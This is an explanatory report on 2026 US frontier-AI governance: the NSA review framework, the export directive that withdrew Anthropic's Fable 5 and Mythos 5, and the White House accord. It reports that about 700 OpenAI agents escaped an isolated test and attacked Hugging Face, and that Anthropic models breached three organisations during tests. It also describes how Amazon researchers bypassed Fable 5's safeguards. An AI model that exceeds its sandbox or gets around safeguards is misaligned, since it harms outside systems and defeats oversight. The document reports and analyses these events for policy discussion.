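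Under the June 2026 order, officials' first task was to build and maintain a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model under the order's definition. Biden's 2023 definition included biological weapons and the evasion of human control.

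The NSA director sets the threshold for designation after consulting Cairncross, the science adviser, the CISA director and, where appropriate, others in the Defense Department. The Commerce Department is not on this list. Officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer may not learn how close its model came to the threshold. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes the benchmark as something "against which industry may assess their models", but the order gives companies no right to use it.

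The framework lets a developer do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

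The 30-day window is counted back from a model's release to trusted partners. That release will usually come before the public one, so the government can have a model for much longer than 30 days before the public does. Press reports, such as *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), often give the window instead as 30 days before public release.

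Trump did not set criteria for choosing trusted partners. The White House wrote in the fact sheet that it was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", but a bank that gets a powerful hacking model a month before its competitors can fix its systems first. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that the choice of partners could create a tiered market in which some companies regularly get the best models early.

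Section 3 ends with a clause saying that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This answers, at least formally, the objection that stopped the May signing. The clause does not prevent the government from using its powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The order also includes the standard disclaimer that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue under it if a review overran.

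### One imaginary model through the dates

Suppose a company has almost finished a model and wants to release it to the public on 10 May 2027, after giving trusted partners four weeks with it.

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 February | The company asks the government whether the model is covered |
| 8 March | The NSA director designates it a covered frontier model |
| 13 March | The government's access begins, 30 days before the partners' access |
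| 12 April | Trusted partners, such as a bank and an electricity company, get the model |
| 10 May | The public gets the model |

The government would get access 58 days before public release. If the window instead ran back from the public release, as many news reports imply, it would open on 10 April, four weeks later and two days before the partners got the model. The gap would be wider if the partners needed longer, and Trump set no limit on how long they may have a model before the public does.

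Most of these dates depend on the company's choices. It could allow the government five days instead of 30, or skip the process. The NSA has no deadline for its designation. If the director took until 5 April to decide, the company would have to give the government only a week or delay its partners' access. The order also has no rule for a developer that plans to release a model publicly without giving it to trusted partners first, so it is unclear when the window would open.

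Suppose that on 1 April the NSA finds the model can break into a bank's network without human help. Section 3 attaches no consequence to that finding, just as CAISI's agreements attach none to a bad result. The company could give the bank early access to the model so the bank can find and fix the weakness. The company could also ignore the finding, though officials might then use export controls or another existing power.

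The result can also depend on which version of the model the company submits. If the company submits a model in February and then spends six weeks training it to use software tools, the final version may be far better at hacking than the one the NSA tested. Submitting later gives a more accurate result but leaves less time to fix problems. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), officials have since encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

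### Gold Eagle and the national security memorandum

Trump also told the Treasury to work with the NSA, CISA and Cairncross to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws by 2 July 2026. Companies take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates searches for vulnerabilities so that teams do not duplicate or disrupt each other's work, confirms that the flaws are real, and decides which need patches first. For example, if three companies' models found the same weakness in a hospital records system, the clearinghouse could send the software maker one confirmed report instead of three unverified ones.

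The clearinghouse is called Gold Eagle, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), but little else about it is public. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically asked Congress for money to run it in the 2027 budget, and warned that a central store of sensitive vulnerability data would be a target for attackers. Ropes & Gray advised companies to check whether a 2015 law protecting businesses that share cyber threat information would cover what they sent, since litigants might later subpoena it.

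Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on the government's own use of AI. He told the defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The systems that agencies adopt must be reliable and controllable. He also told officials, including the NSA director, to help companies better secure data centres and advanced AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*, the memorandum also requires agencies to diversify their suppliers to avoid depending too heavily on one company.

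Under the order and the memorandum, the NSA has to judge how dangerous a new model is and may also want to use it. These interests need not conflict, but a developer that offers a model for safety review is also showing it to a potential customer.

### What the order means for state law

The order does not address state AI laws. It mentions states only in directing CISA to make it easier for state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Ropes & Gray observed that the order nevertheless strengthens the federal government's position as the main regulator of frontier AI. This may help the administration make a political case for preemption, but the order does not displace any state law.

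The hypothetical state rule requiring developers to publish safety test results ten days before release would therefore also apply to the imaginary model, and its developer would have to publish by 30 April 2027. The developer could not lawfully publish a classified score, but it could publish the results of its own tests.

### The meeting of 4 August

While the agencies wrote the framework, the government reviewed new models informally. Forlini reported that it worked with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July. Google said it had given the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, which it announced on 21 July. De Mooy (2026) wrote in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that GPT-5.6 had first gone through a two-week restricted rollout, and that nobody had defined when the review period started or what would justify extending it.

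On 3 August a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. On 4 August White House staff went through the framework with companies. News reports name Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia among the participants. Forlini also mentioned smaller companies, but a source quoted in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) said only a handful of companies were in the room. Nolan reported that the companies present agreed to the arrangement.

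The White House has not confirmed what the framework contains. Axios' sources described these terms:

- It applies to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It defines neither of these conditions clearly.
- Nothing in it restricts open models after their release.
- During the 30-day review, models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them, and employees have limited access.
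- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

Nolan took the limit on employees to mean the developer's own staff. If so, it would be the most intrusive part of the framework, because a company could lose much of the use of its best model for a month. It would also address a real danger, since an unreleased OpenAI model was involved in July when the company's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Axios' wording could be read another way, though, and the companies have not said how the limit works.

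The exclusion of open models is harder to defend on security grounds. The order itself covers any model that passes the NSA's threshold, whether or not its weights are public. Review before release also matters most for open models, because their developers cannot recall them once released. Nolan pointed out that open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are among those that worry Washington most. The administration could not make Chinese companies join a voluntary American review, but it could have invited American developers of open models.

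Nvidia is a leading American developer of open models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the week before the meeting, though no report shows that he secured the exclusion of open models. Some developers of open models were unhappy with the exclusion because customers might prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies open models might be included later.

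### What the government has released

The administration decided not to publish the framework, although Trump had classified only the benchmark. A White House official told Axios that the government did not have to share a document with everybody just because it was unclassified. Officials still promised companies a public event later in August to promote the framework, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

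On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency was talking to developers to get "access to all the models" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). He did not name the companies or confirm that any had handed over an unreleased model. Access to all models would cover much more than the framework, which applies only to models above a threshold and reportedly leaves out the open ones. Kosiba may have been thinking of models the NSA wants to use as well as those it wants to test.

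In early September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that neither companies nor the government had to publish the results or disclose that a review had taken place.

Researchers and campaigners have tried to get the framework's text through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a request and called final agency decisions like this "textbook public records". Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, filed its own request on 7 August, asking for the framework, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the reviews. It sued four agencies on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s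 secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

The government soon handed over 132 pages, but they revealed very little, judging by the account in Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On 30 October it told Protect Democracy that it was withholding all of another 30 records, totalling 60 pages. They include a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, and a draft order on AI security dated 24 May, three days after Trump cancelled the signing. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the government's list, the government invoked three exemptions to withhold the framework.

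One of these exemptions covers properly classified information, but the White House official's remark in August implied that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified part of it later, or the document may quote from the classified benchmark. Another exemption protects internal deliberations, but courts generally do not let agencies use it to withhold a policy they have already adopted, which supports Hammond's argument. The agencies could still argue that the framework is an offer to companies and not a binding rule.

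The text is not known to have become public since then. The most substantial new information came on 6 December, when VandeHei (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA checks unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. VandeHei also wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", but did not name them or explain which power it had used. If this is accurate, developers are treating the government's objections as more than advice.

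### The argument over secrecy

The NSA has strong reasons to keep the benchmark secret. If it published the tasks, they would soon appear in training data, and a model might score high only because it had seen the answers. If it published the threshold, developers could tune models to score just below it, and foreign intelligence services would learn how skilled at hacking a model has to be before the NSA considers it a serious threat.

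The reason for a review may sometimes need to stay secret. According to VandeHei, at least three developers had told the NSA and CAISI privately since the summer that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. The NSA issued a public warning and guidance for companies in early December. Announcing the pause in July would have pointed other governments towards the same research before banks and agencies had instructions for protecting themselves.

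These reasons do not justify hiding the rules for taking part. Neil Chilson, who had testified against Biden's order and usually wants less regulation, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Officials also say the framework is still evolving, but that is a weak defence because agencies routinely publish guidance and revise it later.

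De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepted that reviewing powerful models before release was reasonable, and pointed to export controls as a precedent. For decades the government published thresholds for controlled goods, such as the key length of encryption products, while keeping its assessment methods classified. De Mooy suggested a similar public screen for AI, such as a list of the cyber capabilities that trigger a review. A developer could then predict whether its model would need a review without learning how the NSA tests it.

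The secrecy also favours companies that already have contacts in the White House. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies left out of the meetings did not know the terms, and Semafor reported concern that they might not volunteer for a review they could not assess in advance. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that the secrecy helps incumbents. The argument is strongest for a start-up whose model is just below the frontier, because it has the least chance of being invited and may need the most help with security. Companies with much weaker models lose little, since the framework would probably not cover them.

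Outsiders cannot tell who gets early access either. De Mooy counted roughly 100 approved organisations by August but found no published criteria for choosing them. It is also unclear whether allied governments qualify as trusted partners. Cairncross's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American tests were complete, according to a Politico report summarised in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, but the institute tested OpenAI's Astra before release.

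More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). They want it public for different reasons. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime" that could be more arbitrary than anything under Biden. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants firmer rules, called it "the rulebook" for keeping companies from endangering the public, and argued that it cannot work if only the companies have read it.

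Both complaints stem partly from the lack of any stated consequence for failing a review. If a failed review has no effect, the framework protects the public only as far as companies choose to act on the findings. If officials can in practice hold back a model, the developer needs to know the grounds and how to appeal. De Mooy proposed that a model be released by default when its review period ends, unless the government cites a legal power and gives written reasons. This would keep the tests secret but make it possible to hold officials to a deadline. The administration could adopt the proposal without Congress, though a developer would need a statute or a contract to enforce it.

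### The NSA and CAISI

CAISI already had agreements with five developers when Trump signed the order, and it continues to exist alongside the new process. The two agencies do similar technical work but differ in almost everything else:

| | CAISI | NSA under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Department | Commerce | Defense |
| Dangers it looks for | Cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons | Advanced cyber capabilities |
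| When it gets a model | Before and after public release, under each agreement | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get it |
| Published results | A few, including the DeepSeek evaluation | None known |
| Other work | Standards and contact with the AI industry | Foreign intelligence and protection of classified networks |

The case for the NSA is mainly about expertise. VandeHei called it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the best models and handle an encryption emergency. It has tens of thousands of personnel, as well as tools that CAISI's staff may never see. Jessica Ji of CSET told CNN in May that CAISI lacked the staff and computing power that large technology companies can devote to testing. NSA staff are also better placed to judge whether a model can break into a well-defended network, because breaking into such networks is part of their job.

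CAISI's public reports on DeepSeek and OpenAI's o1 let outsiders compare models and question the agency's methods. De Mooy wrote that, days after the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports of its assessments. If this is right, the order's secrecy now extends to an agency that had been fairly open.

Ropes & Gray warned that the NSA's role could also make it harder to persuade companies outside the United States to join, because they could face objections at home if they gave their models to American intelligence for secret tests. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objects to the agency's role and told Fortune that AI oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

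The June order puts the NSA in charge of the reviews and gives CAISI no named role. A civilian agency could instead lead them and borrow NSA specialists for the hacking tests, which is roughly how CAISI's TRAINS Taskforce already works. Under the order, a developer with an agreement could send the same model to both agencies, and CAISI might clear it on cybersecurity while the NSA did not. The order has no procedure for settling such a disagreement.

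## The export directive against Anthropic's models

Trump's June order gives officials no power to hold back a model, but ten days after he signed it, the Commerce Department used export law to take Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 off the market. Both were successors to Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that had alarmed governments in April.

### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to anyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that Anthropic trusted to use it for cyber defence. Federal officials had helped red-team Fable 5 in the weeks before its release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted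 to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the finding, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). David Sacks, by then co-chair of a presidential advisory council, said that the White House asked Amodei to fix or withdraw the model and that he declined.

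At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes the main instruction that, until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. In export law a foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the licence requirement covered British hospitals, Canadian programmers and Anthropic's own engineers on work visas.

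Lutnick had not forbidden Anthropic to serve Americans, but the company could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone the same day, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the following Monday. By then more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, had signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

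Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June he let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list had more than 100 organisations, all of them American. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". He left the controls on Fable 5 in place until 30 June, when he withdrew the controls on both models.

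| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small group chosen by Anthropic |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | The US organisations on Lutnick's list |
| 1 July | The public, with a stricter filter | The listed US organisations, with others to follow |

### How Commerce can control an export by letter

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018 to govern exports of dual-use items, meaning civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's BIS, which drafted Biden's quarterly reporting rule, applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS usually controls exports by publishing lists of items and the destinations for which they need a licence.

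It can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, notifying it that a particular export now needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once, and BIS does not have to publish it or ask for comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but that none had been as broad as this one.

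Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The other is a section of the Act that lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that section before.

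The regulation is a poor fit for the ban because it concerns a short list of countries, while Lutnick applied the ban worldwide. The government could argue that a narrower ban would have let some restricted users through, because Anthropic had no way to tell an ordinary customer in Canada from a Russian officer with a Canadian account. That argument does not justify including Anthropic's foreign employees, whom the company could identify.

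In a letter of 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House questioned the use of the Act (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that Congress requires before Commerce identifies an emerging technology for control. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, partly answered at a House hearing in July, saying that the directive had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

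### When access counts as an export

If Anthropic gave a copy of Fable 5's weights to a Canadian programmer working in Denver on a temporary visa, the regulations would treat this release of technology to a foreign person as an export to Canada, even though nothing had left Colorado. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered weights the cleanest fit for export control.

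But customers do not receive the weights. The programmer types a question, the model runs on a server, and she gets back an answer. Commerce had to treat this exchange as a release of the model, and its own past positions make that difficult:

- In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown found the opinions still on its website.
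- In 2016 BIS explained that merely potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.
- In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Members would hardly have needed to do so if BIS already had the power.

As with the failed moratorium on state laws, judges may be reluctant to read much into a bill that has not become law. The government's most likely reply to the rest of the argument is that models can be distilled, meaning that someone can send a model huge numbers of questions and train another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters with an analogy to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The rule on deemed exports does not cover object code,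 even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the article argues, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat session a controlled release.

Rozenshtein described a different theory that treats the model's answers as the export. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, so a working explanation of how to use controlled hacking software might qualify as technology. Users do receive the answers. But this theory supports controlling only certain answers, and most Fable 5 users never ask for them. To justify banning all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that the safeguards could not block the dangerous answers.

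Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic whose software drafts and manages legal cases, employs developers in Canada and lost access to Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the directive, The Next Web (2026) reported. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that Lutnick had exceeded his authority under the Act and that no export classification covers a model in the cloud. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which left little for the judge to block, and no ruling on these arguments has been found.

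### The dispute over the safeguards

In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk of diversion to military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern, but did not explain how it would happen. Sacks gave the public version of the government's case, saying the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. After testing other models on the same material, it reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow bypass, no developer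 could release anything new.

This is a good answer to Amazon's demonstration, although Anthropic ran the tests itself. It is less convincing about what might have followed. On 9 June Xander Davies of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that his team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic maintained that nobody had yet found one. Officials could reasonably have expected more serious bypasses, but Anthropic had warned of them when it released the model, which the government had already tested.

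Kessler told the House hearing that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said assessing models was CAISI's job. Yet according to Anthropic, CAISI's government researchers tested both the safeguards in place on the day of the ban and the improved ones, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Commerce has not published an assessment that would settle the matter.

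Some commentators suspected retaliation, because in March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use Claude for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. But officials also restricted the next model from OpenAI, which had no such dispute with the administration.

### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that monitors conversations and blocks risky requests. It blocks the technique that Amazon reported in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often, and those requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

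Anthropic made four broader commitments to the government:

- early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with its own staff helping the testers;
- prompt notice of significant bypasses and patterns of misuse;
- staff and computing power for joint research;
- work with other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. He added that he could require a licence again "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic had offered similar cooperation before June, but it could now lose its foreign customers if it broke its commitments. From 30 June Anthropic needed no licence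 to give Mythos 5 to anyone, but it continued to coordinate with the government over which other organisations would get it.

Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for the severity of bypasses. It would score how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first measure. An agreed scale would have helped in June, when neither side could point to a standard for when officials should act. But the companies writing it have an interest in keeping their models on sale.

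### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

By 25 June, the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

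OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released the model to a limited group, which Quartz (2026) put at 20 partners. Altman told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI sent in names and officials gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). OpenAI said the model had not crossed the "Critical" cyber threshold in its own safety policy. It said the arrangement was voluntary but should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who defend networks.

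CAISI tested GPT-5.6 further while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the first customers got access. A source told Axios that the administration had given a green light, but a White House official rejected the phrase. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), citing the ban on mandatory licensing in Trump's June order.

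### What the government can compel

The official was right about the text. Neither Trump's June order nor any federal statute requires a developer to submit a model for testing, and OpenAI could lawfully have refused the request. But a refusal would have come two weeks after a letter from Lutnick shut its rival Anthropic out of every foreign market. Asked in July whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the June order.

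Officials therefore cannot order a test, but they can pressure companies that refuse one. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act may let them demand information, as Biden did. The government can also stop buying from a company. An export letter is the harshest of these tools because it takes effect within hours. Cooperation gives little protection against it, since Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before release and still lost the model three days after release.

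The power also has limits. It covers only foreign persons, so a developer able to verify nationality could keep its American customers, though it would still lose its foreign ones and many of its own researchers. The regulations exempt software that is already widely disseminated, so BIS would struggle to control a model whose weights anyone can download.

A company that receives such a letter has few formal rights. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the official route is to apply for a licence through a BIS website, and that the ban lasts until BIS revises it by another letter. Lutnick set no criteria for lifting the ban, and Anthropic restored access to its models by negotiating. Companies also have less recourse in court than usual, because Congress exempted the Export Control Reform Act from most of the Administrative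 Procedure Act, the normal basis for challenging an agency. A company would have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the statute or violated the Constitution.

Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, called the result an "informal" licensing regime with "no consistent rules". Rozenshtein wants Congress to replace it with a formal one with real standards and a defined process. Anthropic's position is close to his. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, provided the law guarded against political favouritism.

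Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could, without Congress, use its temporary category for newly controlled items to publish the technical features that make a model a concern. Every developer would then know which models the controls covered. This would address the complaint about secrecy but not the doubt about whether access to a model is an export at all.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, propose dropping export controls on models already in use and regulating AI domestically instead. They argue that foreign customers who can lose access to an American model overnight will turn to open Chinese ones. They cite the Chinese developer Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2 the day after the ban and advertised it as free of borders. Z.ai must have begun developing the model before the ban, so the ban helped its marketing more than its development.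 But European politicians also concluded that depending on Washington is risky.

The best defence of the letter is its speed. If a bypass had opened Mythos 5's hacking abilities to the public, holding a hearing before the shutdown would have been reckless. Kessler also told the House that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". But a statute could allow the same immediate shutdown and then require written reasons and a hearing within two weeks, the time Lutnick took to restore access for the first organisations.

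## The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June because of what foreign users might do with it. In later incidents, AI agents broke into outside systems on their own during their developers' tests. About 700 OpenAI agents, supposedly isolated for a cybersecurity test, attacked Hugging Face in July, according to an August report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Meta also reported a test incident, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to coordinate its pace in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman agreed.

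On 29 September Trump said the United States should not "stifle" AI, according to the Hindustan Times article *Self-policing, internal checks*, which cited Reuters. The same day he hosted nearly two dozen technology leaders for lunch at the White House and signed an accord on safety controls with six of them.

### The four layers

The accord is one page long. Its full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump posted it on Truth Social, so anyone could read it, whereas the administration had kept its August testing framework to what Nolan called a private rulebook. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. The signatories agreed that every company training and deploying frontier models should have four "layers of controls and audits":

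1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They should cover "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
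4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

A developer might require its monitoring software to alert staff within ten minutes when an agent under test contacts an outside computer. That software is an internal control. The internal team could check it by having an agent contact a decoy machine. If the alert took six hours, the team would have to get the fault repaired. The outside auditor could then repeat the exercise and report the result to the board committee, which might ask managers why nobody had noticed the delay earlier.

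These controls address July's failure better than the June order does. Under that order, the NSA measures a model's hacking ability before trusted partners get it, but OpenAI's agents escaped during the company's own testing. The signatories also put alignment into a White House document, after two years of federal testing that focused mainly on what people might do with a model.

The weakness is that auditors check whether the controls are "operating as intended", so, as with Illinois's audits, a company could pass by following a weak rule, such as one that gives staff a week to respond to an alert. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and write the standards themselves.

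The Illinois law also shows how much the signatories left open:

| | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Six companies, by their own promise | Every large frontier developer |
| First audit | No date | 2028, then every year |
| Independence | The word "independent", with no definition | No financial interest in either direction, and no pay that depends on findings |
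| Audit standard | For the companies to write | "Generally accepted auditing standards" |
| Publication | No requirement | A redacted report within 30 days |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The accord also has no rule for a bad audit result. If an auditor found a week before a launch that a company's controls had failed, the company could still launch, as long as its board committee eventually made sure they were fixed.

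Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) compares the accord with the voluntary commitments that Biden obtained in 2023 and notes that many developers already have internal safety teams. The internal half of the accord therefore adds little to what those developers already do. The audit and the board committee add more, and neither was part of the 2023 commitments. However, the accord's four layers do not cover the 2023 commitments on sharing information and protecting model weights.

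### Who signed and who did not

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists some attendees who did not sign, including Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, AMD's Lisa Su and two Palantir executives.

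The absence of Amazon and Microsoft is noticeable because both had signed Biden's commitments. Microsoft's absence probably does not mean that it objects to outside scrutiny, since it had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models.

The signatories wrote the accord as if for the whole industry, but the phrase "training and deploying frontier models" leaves unclear which companies it covers. Crowell & Moring notes that few companies train such models while many deploy them. An insurer that builds a claims assistant on Claude is deploying a frontier model, but it cannot monitor how Anthropic trained it. If the phrase covers only companies that do both, the accord does not apply to the insurer.

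Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step". Amodei was more guarded after the lunch, acknowledging "very real risks" and saying people were still discussing how to address them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". That is a fair summary of the politics, but it slightly understates the text, because companies that had mostly assessed their own safety work agreed in writing to let outsiders check it.

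### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". A company's legal duties come from statutes, regulations, court-made law such as negligence, and contracts. Trump's signature does not make the accord law, because a president needs a statute to bind a private company. The accord does not look like a contract either, since the government promised nothing in return and the text provides no remedy. If Meta never set up its board committee, nobody could sue it for breaking the accord.

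The accord also lacks the threat of a new export licence requirement that Lutnick attached to Anthropic's commitments in June.

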